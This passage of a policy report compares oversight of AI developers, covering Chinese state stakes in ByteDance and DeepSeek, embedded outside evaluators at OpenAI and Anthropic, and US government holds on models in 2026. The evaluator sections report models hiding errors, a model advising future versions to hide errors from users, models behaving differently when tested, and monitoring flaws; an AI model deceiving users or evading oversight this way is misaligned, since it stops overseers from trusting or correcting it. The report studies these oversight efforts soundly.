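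### Party committees and Hangzhou's officials

ByteDance set up a Party branch in 2014 and later a Party committee, which the Jamestown Foundation says "micromanages" the company's operations. In 2020 Lee Hunter, TikTok's general manager for Australia and New Zealand, told an Australian parliamentary hearing that 130 members of ByteDance's senior management belonged to the Party. He said employees' political affiliation did not affect the security of Australian users' data (BNN Bloomberg, 2020). BusinessDay reported in 2019 that Alibaba also had Party cells and that its top executives spent much of their time dealing with government officials.

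The number of members is weak evidence of how a company decides what to build, but it shows how a committee could work without a board vote. If the executives who draft the budget also sit on the Party committee, the committee can change an investment before any director sees it, leaving no formal objection for outsiders to find. This also makes the charge of micromanagement hard to prove or refute.

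Hangzhou, where Alibaba has its headquarters, took a more open approach in September 2019, announcing that it would send "government affairs representatives" to 100 companies to improve communication and help with important projects, according to CNN's *China is sending government officials into companies like Alibaba and Geely* (2019). The postings were part of the city's manufacturing plan. Each company would get one official, who would liaise with the local authorities but would not exert control or take part in corporate matters, according to the South China Morning Post's *China assigns officials to 100 companies in nation’s cradle of private enterprises*. The newspaper presented the scheme as a charm offensive toward private business during the trade war with the United States.

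The city's directives did not name the companies, but state media identified Alibaba, the carmaker Geely and others, Horwitz reported. Alibaba said it understood the plan was meant to improve the business environment and that the plan would not interfere with its operations, according to BNN Bloomberg. A news report republished by the Central Tibetan Administration, the Tibetan government in exile, called the announcement "vaguely worded" and said officials in the province had not answered requests for comment.

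Hangzhou's officials formally had less power than American resident inspectors, who can start enforcement cases. They could help a company get a permit quickly, but they could presumably also delay one. The city's assurance that they would stay out of corporate matters left open what they could ask to see and whom they would tell.

### Measuring the effect

Several studies suggest that firms with state investment innovate more. *State capital involvement, managerial sentiment and firm innovation performance* (2022) cites Zeng and Guo, who found that small firms in Shanghai had much greater capacity for innovation where the state had invested. Wu (not the ByteDance director) found that partly state-owned firms innovated more than other types. The 2022 paper attributes this to state-backed firms having more cash, which makes it easier for them to invest enough.

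These findings don't apply to special management shares. The explanation for them depends on the money firms receive from the state, and 2 million yuan made no difference to ByteDance's budget. The state may also choose firms that were already innovative, in which case its investment did not cause the difference.

The effect of a 1 per cent state share is hard to isolate because few companies would make a suitable comparison. Milhaupt and Zheng (2015), quoted in *Volatility Spillovers in China's Real Estate Crisis* (2026), argue that virtually all large and successful Chinese firms have close connections to the state, whoever owns them. Comparing ByteDance before and after April 2021 would not isolate the effect either, because regulators were cracking down on the whole technology industry at the time. If ByteDance cut an investment that summer, it might have been reacting to an antitrust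 case against a competitor.

Wu's right to appoint the chief censor is strong evidence that the state wanted the share for control over censorship, but Chinese platforms were already censoring their users, so it doesn't show how much more they removed because of him. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent fell on the day in January 2023 when investors read that the state was taking stakes in the companies' units. The one-day fall shows that investors disliked the news, but they may have feared a wider crackdown more than a state director.

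### DeepSeek's state investors

DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, raised its first outside money in June 2026, about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). The private investors, including Tencent, invested through a partnership that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls. They got no votes and can't sell for five years. A state fund, the National AI Industry Investment Fund, invested directly and got voting rights and no five-year limit on selling, according to CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026), a newsletter analysis that relies on other outlets' reporting.

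The state fund invested about 1 billion yuan, which would buy roughly 0.25 per cent of the company at the valuation CIW gives. Liang controls about 84 per cent, so the fund could not block a decision in an ordinary vote. CIW also writes of a "seat", but the reporting it cites describes voting rights, and it is unclear whether any particular decision needs the fund's consent. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same deal, that it secured the founder's control. The investor's identity is also uncertain. In May, JawaPos' *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026), citing Fortune, named a different state fund, which usually backs chipmakers.

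The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that "some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions" joined DeepSeek's second round of nearly $16 billion that autumn. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reported that company records in November listed two state-owned telecom operators, China Mobile and China Telecom, among the investors in the partnership DeepSeek used for the round. If that partnership works like the one in June, neither operator has a vote.

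State investors also have little reason to hold spending back. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes national funds committing hundreds of billions of yuan to AI companies, faster than the industry can absorb the money. State-linked investors took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, up from fewer than ten a year before 2018, according to PitchBook data reported by JawaPos. A director who represents such a fund is more likely to question delays in building a data centre than to oppose its construction.

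### How Beijing stopped a sale

The clearest case of the Chinese government blocking an AI deal involved no official inside the company. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), moved from Beijing to Singapore in 2025 and sold itself to Meta that December. Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reports a price of around $2 billion. The commerce ministry announced a review on 8 January. From March the government barred the two co-founders from leaving China, and on 27 April the state planning agency's office for reviewing foreign investment ordered the companies to undo the sale, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*.

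Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) reported that the order blocking the acquisition was a one-line notice that cited laws and regulations without elaborating. The order came four months after Meta completed the purchase. A state director at Manus could have alerted the government before the sale, when stopping it would have cost everyone less. But the government blocked the deal without one, partly because the founders were within its reach even though the company had moved. Fortune (2026) notes that Beijing routinely stops people from leaving the country if it might investigate them.

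That month, the same agency and other regulators also told several technology companies, including the AI developers Moonshot AI and StepFun, to reject American investment unless the government approved it, according to The Indian Express' *China to curb US investment in tech companies*, citing Bloomberg. In May, a spokesman said the government had "never required" technology companies to refuse foreign investment, but that such investment must not harm national security, according to The Standard's *China does not make tech firms reject foreign investment, NDRC says*. The two accounts are compatible because companies that need approval for American investment don't have to refuse all foreign investment.

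Officials also met Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access to their best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). A government that can call companies in for such talks has less need for a formal veto on their boards.

### Nobody can show where the mandate ends

The Chinese government says the shares were meant to let media companies grow while the state kept some influence, that Hangzhou's officials were there to help, and that the review of foreign investment protects national security. Critics argue that the formal powers matter less than the Party's authority over everyone involved. A 2023 submission to Australia's Senate said ByteDance was subject to "de facto control", according to the Washington Examiner's *New details on TikTok ties to the Chinese Communist Party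 revealed*. Leicht uses China as a warning against placing government officials inside AI developers.

Wu's known rights cover subjects such as investment plans and content, but unlike the rules at EDF and the Belgian gas companies, they include no test for when he should object. A ByteDance manager who doesn't know what Wu might oppose has good reason to ask him about everything, including matters outside his formal powers. His influence could then grow without any recorded objections, and outsiders could not tell whether he was protecting the public, enforcing the Party's line or doing very little.

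This vagueness also hurts the company. In March 2023 an American congressman, Dan Crenshaw, asked TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, whether the Chinese Communist Party controlled TikTok. Chew said no, and Crenshaw cited the state's golden share in ByteDance in reply, according to The Wire China (2023). Chew could not point to a published rule that kept the state's director out of TikTok's affairs. An American AI developer with a government monitor on its board could face the same question from customers in Europe or Asia and would need such a rule to answer them.

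## Outside evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI

The outsiders who began working inside American AI developers in 2026 come from private research organisations. Most have a specific question to answer about the models, and some have published the terms they work under. None is publicly known to have the power to delay a training run or refuse a chip contract. ByteDance's state director, by contrast, has a formal say over investment plans but no published criteria for using it.

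The industry calls them embedded evaluators, meaning researchers from an outside organisation who work inside a developer to assess its models and safeguards.

### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps, according to the news agency ANI: embedded evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that OpenAI would match that commitment, thezvi writes.

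Both companies promised evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, who can search the company's code, read colleagues' messages and ask almost anyone a question without first explaining what she expects to find. This matters because an evaluator limited to a fixed list of documents can only check for problems that somebody thought of when drawing up the list.

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, the version of a model the company was about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that isn't enough. First, a model can do damage before it is released. Second, much of the risk depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and a test of the model can't reveal those. Third, a model may recognise that it is being tested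 and behave differently.

Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion. But its main example, the Hugging Face attack, supports the conclusion well, because a test of a finished model would have come too late.

Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published four areas for outside evaluators to assess and seven principles for them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The principles give the company time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that an attacker could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that a model deceives its users, who would benefit from knowing at once.

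### Three weeks inside OpenAI

Before the pledges, OpenAI had tried a small version of the idea. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. The researchers could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. CNA reported that OpenAI had them escorted on site and gave them devices that never left the building.

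The two researchers found several flaws in the monitoring. OpenAI said it had since repaired all the flaws that affected the safeguards on its working systems, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. The researchers assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was expanding it.

OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future.

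Readers of the summary therefore had to trust the evaluators' account of the flaws and OpenAI's account of the repairs. Still, two outsiders found real problems in three weeks, which suggests that OpenAI's own staff had missed them.

The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack that summer had too little time to analyze all the material themselves. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit started with two days on site and eventually got six. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

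### Six researchers at Anthropic

In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR employee-level access. Six researchers would work inside the company, three times as many as in the OpenAI pilot. John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, called the agreement the best news he had seen all week, because companies rarely volunteer for this kind of scrutiny.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He thought Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners weakened the company's case, because large banks get much bigger teams.

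Krell's more important argument is that an evaluator who may read everything an employee can read will receive risk reviews, training records, incident reports and test results faster than she can study them. He expects that a team of six that also has to design its own tests would spend most of its capacity keeping up. Bank examiners face the same difficulty.

METR could use AI to help with the reading, but the Hugging Face investigators tried that and did not much trust the results. So six researchers with employee-level access will probably have to limit themselves to a few questions. Krell proposed judging Anthropic by whether it adds evaluators as its models become more capable, which an outsider could easily check.

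The comparison with banks doesn't show how many evaluators are enough. A bank examination team covers bad loans, cash, governance and several lines of business, while evaluators at an AI developer may need to cover only the dangers of its models. A small team may be able to do that if it can choose what to examine.

### Four organisations, four assignments

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor has a separate assignment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said the work also supported its commitments under the White House Accord.

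Apollo is studying whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's internal tests of how far models do what their developers intend (alignment). It wants to know how well those tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

METR's main task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the developer rewards it for doing them well. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and will see samples of checkpoints, task attempts and monitoring records. METR and OpenAI also provisionally agreed on a second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

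According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have, including the training code and the simulated tasks used to train models.

The last of the four, Goodfire, does interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal calculations. It will analyse training runs to find and fix unwanted behaviour, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. This looks a lot like contract work to thezvi, who also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A company that helps to fix a model is badly placed to judge independently whether the fix worked, however good its findings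 may be.

The table compares the summer pilot with the two November agreements whose evaluators described their terms most fully. It draws on CNA, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR and Redwood pilot | Apollo | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| People inside OpenAI | Two | Six | Number not announced |
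| Length | Three weeks, from 21 July 2026 | Four months | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
| Subject | Monitoring of AI agents | Whether models work against their developers | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| What the public gets | A broad summary | Two reports | One report, on released models only |
| Can the evaluators say how redactions affected their work? | Not independently | Yes | Yes |

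### What Apollo may see

Apollo will test four claims:

1. OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive for subversion, which means covertly undermining the safeguards on themselves or their successors.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
4. If a model did reason its way towards subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

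OpenAI has already reported behaviour of this kind. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

To test the claims, Apollo will get relevant code and data, and results from reinforcement learning, including the rewards and any available records of the model's reasoning. It can also query checkpoints saved partway through training. This access is limited to the agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

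That last promise is valuable but hard to enforce. Evidence that an unreleased model misbehaved will usually contain details about the model that OpenAI has good reason to protect, so the company could often withhold the evidence on legitimate grounds. Apollo would then have to judge OpenAI's motives without seeing it.

Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. Its researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. By contrast, employees at an American nuclear plant can take a safety concern straight to the resident inspector. An OpenAI engineer who fears for her job is unlikely to raise a concern with Apollo if her employer must be told first.

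### What Apollo may publish

Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on the remaining three claims. In each, it will describe its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its conclusions and readers' ability to check them.

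Under a stricter rule, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI provides a formal attestation. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an approved engineer tells an Apollo researcher that OpenAI trained a model for two days with one of its monitors switched off. Apollo can report the gap if the training records it can see confirm this. If those days fall outside the agreed period, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI might decline because the engineer was mistaken, or because the story is true and embarrassing. Apollo could report the refusal, but readers would presumably not learn what the engineer had said, so they couldn't tell why OpenAI had refused.

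Apollo calls its right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the agreement. This right is a clear improvement on the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions on their own. If Apollo reported that OpenAI had removed the evidence for its most important conclusion, investors and governments would at least know what to ask about.

The right doesn't make up for missing evidence, though. A government that wanted to act on a finding would need to see the evidence behind it, and the company might challenge the decision in court.

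### Transluce and the models that nobody outside can see

Transluce's agreement is narrower, but its findings can reach OpenAI's board. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models and read their raw reasoning. They can also review selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and OpenAI's safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough. They may ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

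At least one of the models is for internal use only, and Transluce may not publish any results about it. The public will therefore learn from Transluce only about models that outsiders can already test to some extent. This is a serious limit, because one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators was that models can be dangerous before release.

Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This would make it harder for a manager to suppress a finding, because directors would have read it. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee, either directly or after raising them with OpenAI's executives. However, the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, so a government would learn of the findings this way only if the committee chose to share them.

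Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, which removes one conflict of interest, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and lends it workspace. But Transluce hopes to conduct a broader assessment in early 2027, and OpenAI has not yet agreed to the details. This gives Transluce some reason to soften its criticism of OpenAI.

OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds for denying someone access to trade secrets, but a public regulator could do the same vetting without giving the company a chance to turn away a critic. The German bank N26 paid its special commissioner, but the regulator appointed the commissioner and set the fee.

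### The dispute over "employee-like access"

The November terms disappointed many AI safety researchers, who compared them with Altman's promise in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that each assessor had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She considered interviews important because employees "help you find your blind spots".

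Access to Slack matters for much the same reason. A safety report records a team's decision, but messages from the week before may contain an engineer's doubts about it. At Davis-Besse, the nuclear plant where regulators delayed a shutdown, some of the most revealing evidence showed who had disagreed with the decision and how managers had counted the votes. An evaluator who saw only the final documents would probably have missed it.

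Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation, said the company was quietly walking back an "awkward overpromise". He thought embedded auditing would work only if auditors got an employee's access instead of a specific job. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety employees, so he had reason to be angry with the company. But he had also seen how an outside investigation worked there, and Transluce supports him on the main fact, saying its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

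Mother Jones makes a broader criticism, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors examine, or let it set different terms for each of them. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. thezvi is more positive. He welcomes credible evaluators doing useful work that nobody had forced OpenAI to accept, and hopes the pilots will lead to the access Altman promised, but he thinks that, as things stand, they break that promise.

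OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a way to get statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

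The point about standards is only partly right. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. OpenAI could fairly answer that the evaluators wrote this standard themselves, since the forum's chair also works for Transluce. But the lack of a standard doesn't explain the gap between the promise and the terms, because "employee-like access" already sets one, and OpenAI knows what its own researchers can open on their first day.

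Confidentiality is a better reason for restricting evaluators. AI companies worry that evaluators might carry proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA, and METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. This could cause trouble even if a METR researcher leaks nothing. If she learns at one company that a training method fails, she can hardly forget it when a colleague asks about the other company. OpenAI's protocols therefore cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Concern about confidentiality might justify keeping an evaluator away from details of future products, but it is a weaker reason for a list of approved conversation partners, who could be as indiscreet as anyone else.

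### Compute budgets and training runs

An evaluator given everything Altman promised would still be far from a monitor with a veto. Employee-level access would let the evaluator see what ordinary employees see, but those employees don't normally approve chip contracts and can't halt a training run because they disagree with it.

The evaluators at OpenAI are not publicly known to see its compute budgets. OpenAI says they may get access to checkpoints, source code, data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with researchers, but it doesn't mention spending plans, supplier contracts or decisions about how to divide compute between projects. METR may be able to work out roughly how much compute went into the run it examines, but it would learn little from that about the company's next purchase. At Anthropic, METR has wider access and may be able to read about planned runs,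 if employees at its level can.

The evaluators also depend on the company for the compute they use themselves. OpenAI will supply Apollo with the tools and compute for its tests and pay for Transluce's. A company could weaken an assessment by giving the evaluators too little compute to run their experiments, even if it gave them every document they requested.

The embedded evaluators lack power over training. Suppose Apollo finds in its second month that one kind of practice task rewards a model for hiding its errors, and OpenAI plans to use the same tasks in a much larger run that begins on Monday. Apollo can tell the researchers it works with, and they may well agree to change the tasks. If they don't, Apollo has no announced right to delay the run. It can describe the problem in its report, but OpenAI will first check the report for confidential information, and the run may have finished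 before anyone outside sees the report.

Of these evaluators, Goodfire will be closest to the decision to stop a training run, since it will monitor runs to help debug them. It could be the first outsider to notice a run going wrong. It would tell OpenAI's researchers, who would decide whether to stop the run.

Evaluators do have influence. OpenAI repaired the monitoring flaws that METR and Redwood found, although neither could order it to. Managers who know a report is coming have a reason to fix problems before it appears. An evaluator could also leave and say why, if its agreement allows that. These pressures work best when a repair is easy or the embarrassment would be great, and less well when the developer would have to give up weeks of training while a competitor carries on.

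### How much a finding should count

Apollo Research recognised this problem before it signed with OpenAI. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, it warned that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in decisions about frontier development, or if access or resources are too limited. Apollo's principle asks the company to let the findings affect what it builds but, unlike a veto, leaves the decision with the company.

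Apollo proposes that the developer make specific safety claims, which the evaluator then tries to verify or disprove and reports on publicly. Apollo says it borrowed many of its ideas from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries, and it describes the principles as a minimal starting point. They address only one danger, the loss of control over models that covertly subvert their developers, so a finding under them would not cover other dangers, such as a model's help with biological weapons.

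The claims resemble the strategic plan that EDF writes for itself. In both cases an outsider judges the company against a text the company helped to write, so the company can't easily call the test unfair. But a minister can hold EDF to its plan, whereas the consequence of Apollo disproving one of OpenAI's claims depends on OpenAI.

A sensible rule would also give much more weight to a discovery of attempted subversion by six researchers in four months than to their failure to find any. One clear case of a model tampering with its monitoring would disprove the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, but thousands of clean transcripts would not prove it, because the evaluators may have looked in the wrong place or the model may have hidden its reasoning.

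The limits of current testing methods make a clean result even weaker evidence. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from results beyond the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that moving from one model to a system of several agents adds so many sources of variation that "it's a mess". The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents working together, so the cases that most worry evaluators are also among the hardest to test well.

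This uncertainty is a reason to be careful about letting an evaluator stop a run because of one ambiguous test. But OpenAI relies on the same immature science when it claims that a run is safe to continue. Under the November agreements, OpenAI still decides what happens when the evidence is poor.

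## American government power to stop AI models in 2026

The outside evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic can't stop a model, but the American government held models back three times in 2026 without placing anyone inside either company. In April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access to its Mythos model. In June the Commerce Department imposed rules that led Anthropic to withdraw two newer models, and OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Each time, the government restricted who could use a finished model but did not restrict training runs or chip contracts.

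### The objection to Mythos

Anthropic unveiled Mythos in early April and judged it too dangerous for general release because it could find and exploit flaws in widely used software. About 50 organisations had access, including operators of critical infrastructure and the National Security Agency (NSA), according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*. Anthropic wanted to add about 70 more, which matches the total of 120 reported in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). On 29 April an official confirmed that the administration had told Anthropic it disagreed with the plan, as Lowenkron and Anderson reported in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*.

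Officials worried about security, with some reason, since a small group of unauthorised users had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Officials also feared that Anthropic had too little computing power to serve more customers without slowing the government's use of the model. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

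The second worry matters for an investment veto because the obvious remedy for a shortage of compute is to lease more chips. A monitor who had blocked Anthropic's leases on safety grounds would have made the White House's problem worse.

There is no public sign that officials cited a law against the expansion, and without a formal order Anthropic had nothing to appeal. But it had good reason to listen, because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk in March after it sought limits on the military's use of its models, and the White House had only just begun to repair relations. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that regulating by contract gives a huge amount of power to the agency that negotiates it. Anthropic said it was discussing additional users with the government, so it seems to have treated the objection as the start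 of a negotiation.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that export controls now applied to Fable 5, the company's new public model, and to the more capable Mythos 5. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the controls covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons. Anthropic needed a licence even to let its own foreign employees use the models.

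The order formally restricted only foreigners, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company therefore switched both models off for everyone, including American customers, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

According to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), the order came about a day after a warning from Amazon. Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found a "jailbreak", a way around the models' safeguards, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that NSA reviewers also raised concerns. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends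 Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers, so a shutdown could cost Amazon money. That makes its warning somewhat more credible, although Amazon also develops its own AI models. Rasser complains that the government had no established way to check one company's claim about another. It is unclear whether anyone independent confirmed the jailbreak before Lutnick wrote his letter.

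The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and rules under which giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known use of export controls of this kind. Rasser cites a Harvard Law Review analysis that questions whether the rules fit, because the software never leaves the country when a foreigner types a question into a model on an American server. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, filed the first lawsuit, arguing that no statute allowed the directive.

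Anthropic was in a weak position to contest the order because Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not easily show that the concern was wrong or that it had fixed the problem, so it negotiated instead. The Commerce Department dropped the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, and access returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

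Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Congress had not passed a law requiring developers to get models approved.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing or any other requirement to get permission before release. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without a statute, and that the courts would have blocked it. The Commerce Department avoided this obstacle by using export law.

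OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The administration approved a broad launch by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI cooperated but said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) by RANE, a risk consultancy. RANE warned that restrictions on releases and exports could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

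The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, doubts that OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary, since the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but the think tank infers OpenAI's motive largely from the timing. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation also saw an involuntary licensing system in operation.

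The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and says the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It objects to leaving the decision to a president acting in secret. He could, for example, hold back one company's model while letting a competitor his family had invested in release its own.

The administration reportedly finished the review framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still secret on 13 October, and that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could read it or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent criticisms.

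A company that can't read the framework knows even less about what the government will oppose than a buyer of Elf-Aquitaine shares did. There is good reason to keep some of it secret, because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to pass them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests classifying the tests but publishing a threshold for compute or capability, so that developers at least know whether the government will review their models.

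### The testing centre and the White House

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, tests AI models for the government. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has no permanent director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the President's science policy director, according to CNA's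 *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report in The Information. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, reported that the administration had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought the centre might gain influence and money from being closer to the President.

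A tester whose findings reach the President's staff quickly could help stop a dangerous model in time. But if the centre doesn't publish its results, outsiders can't tell whether the White House followed them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also a government agency, publishes the assessments of its resident inspectors at nuclear plants.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This is consistent with its objection in June, since a company can want competent government tests and still oppose needing permission for every release. OpenAI may also prefer Commerce Department scientists to security officials, who might be quicker to delay a launch.

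### Self-policing under the White House Accord

The White House Accord of September is voluntary and gives the government no power to stop a model. Trump described it as "tremendous self-policing". By November the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether the signatories kept their promises, according to the Associated Press.

Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton's task is to coordinate government efforts to keep the American lead in AI, which is different from a regulator's job. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the appointments treat model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy and executive discretion.

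Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also joined the force. Rasser notes that earlier in the year Michael had publicly called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex". If the force advised against an Anthropic release, the company would find it hard to tell whether the advice reflected a safety judgment or a grudge, so a company might want written criteria.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

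The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would replace some of this discretion with a defined emergency power. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July, and Democrat Lori Trahan was among its original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

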